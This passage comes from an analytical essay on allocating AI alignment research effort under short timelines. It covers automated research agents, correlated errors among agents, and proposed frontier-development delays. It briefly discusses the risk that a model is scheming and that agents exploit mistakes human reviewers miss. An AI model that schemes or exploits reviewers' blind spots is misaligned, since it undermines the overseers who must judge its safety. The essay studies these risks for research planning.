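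Many alignment problems offer no such feedback. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are most concerned about tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about a stronger one. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Because the agents share weights and training data, they will also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The argument doesn't assume that any agent is trying to deceive.

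Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, and agents write ten papers that each double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on an assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is false, the chance is about 5%. A company that overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk about fiftyfold. It might then deploy the model before anyone noticed the mistake.

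Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing resources between research directions is one of the tasks that are hard to supervise. Laboratories therefore can't safely assume that capable agents will divide research effort well. An agent that is excellent at improving test scores may be poor at noticing which research agenda is missing.

In the extended model, the effect of adding agents depends heavily on whether they add independent work. Suppose 20 people have three years, and 40 agents join them, each as useful as a person. The best split is again 42 on the stronger approach and 18 on the weaker one. If the agents can work only on the stronger approach, because it has tests they can use, two people should join them and the other 18 should work on the weaker one. Automation would then be a reason for people to leave the popular, measurable agendas.

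But 40 agents may add much less than 40 workers would. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. If the agents' work overlapped as much, 40 agents would count as two extra workers. With 22 workers and k at 0.03, kN is 0.66, just below the 0.69 needed to justify dividing effort. The study used much older models, and duplicated ideas are not quite the same as duplicated work. A laboratory could measure the overlap in its own agents' proposals before deciding where to put its people.

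### Slow theory as a starting point

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on alignment, argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that a short deadline is not a reason to drop theoretical agendas. If a theory of how agents form goals needs 15 years, adding people will not finish it in two, but he argues that people can hand the incomplete theory to the first AI systems able to continue it. Without a choice of partly developed agendas, people would have to rely more on those systems' own judgement about what to study.

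The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some indirect support. When they removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though these were again single runs. Nearly everything the agents tried on sycophancy built on one paper from 2023. Published work can apparently guide a large amount of automated research years later.

However, when Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from an individual researcher's written idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents can choose well among known methods when they can see from a score which is working. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the agents in both groups had read the same literature.

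Nobody has such a score for a theory of goals or a theory of systems that accept correction. Agents could produce many plausible theorems about the wrong definitions, and their supervisors might not notice. A theorist with two years left might therefore contribute more by working out what would count as progress than by proving more results. Clear definitions, known dead ends and examples that a correct theory must handle would make the agents' work easier to check. This gives theorists a reason to write up unfinished work now, while they can still correct misunderstandings.

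The defence fails if AI systems become dangerous before they become useful for theory, or if companies use them almost entirely to build stronger models. In those cases, the work on monitoring and security in Hobbhahn's plan would matter more.

### Can delays buy enough time?

AI timelines depend partly on companies' choices, and some companies have begun to discuss lengthening them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but called for slowing down. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months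 apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research at the company continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

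The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day promise almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks.

For a field of about 700 people, two or three days are roughly five person-years of work, and five months are about 290. The six-week delay can still be worthwhile for its stated purpose, since Anthropic will have more time to secure the next model before it exists. But neither delay would change how a field should divide its effort. On the scale in the table, five extra months would extend a one-year deadline to less than a year and a half, far short of the three and a half years at which dividing effort becomes worthwhile.

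Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. If governments reached such an agreement, slow research agendas would have time to produce results, and the field would need people who still knew how to work on them. Closing those agendas now would save a few salaries but leave the field less able to use the extra years.
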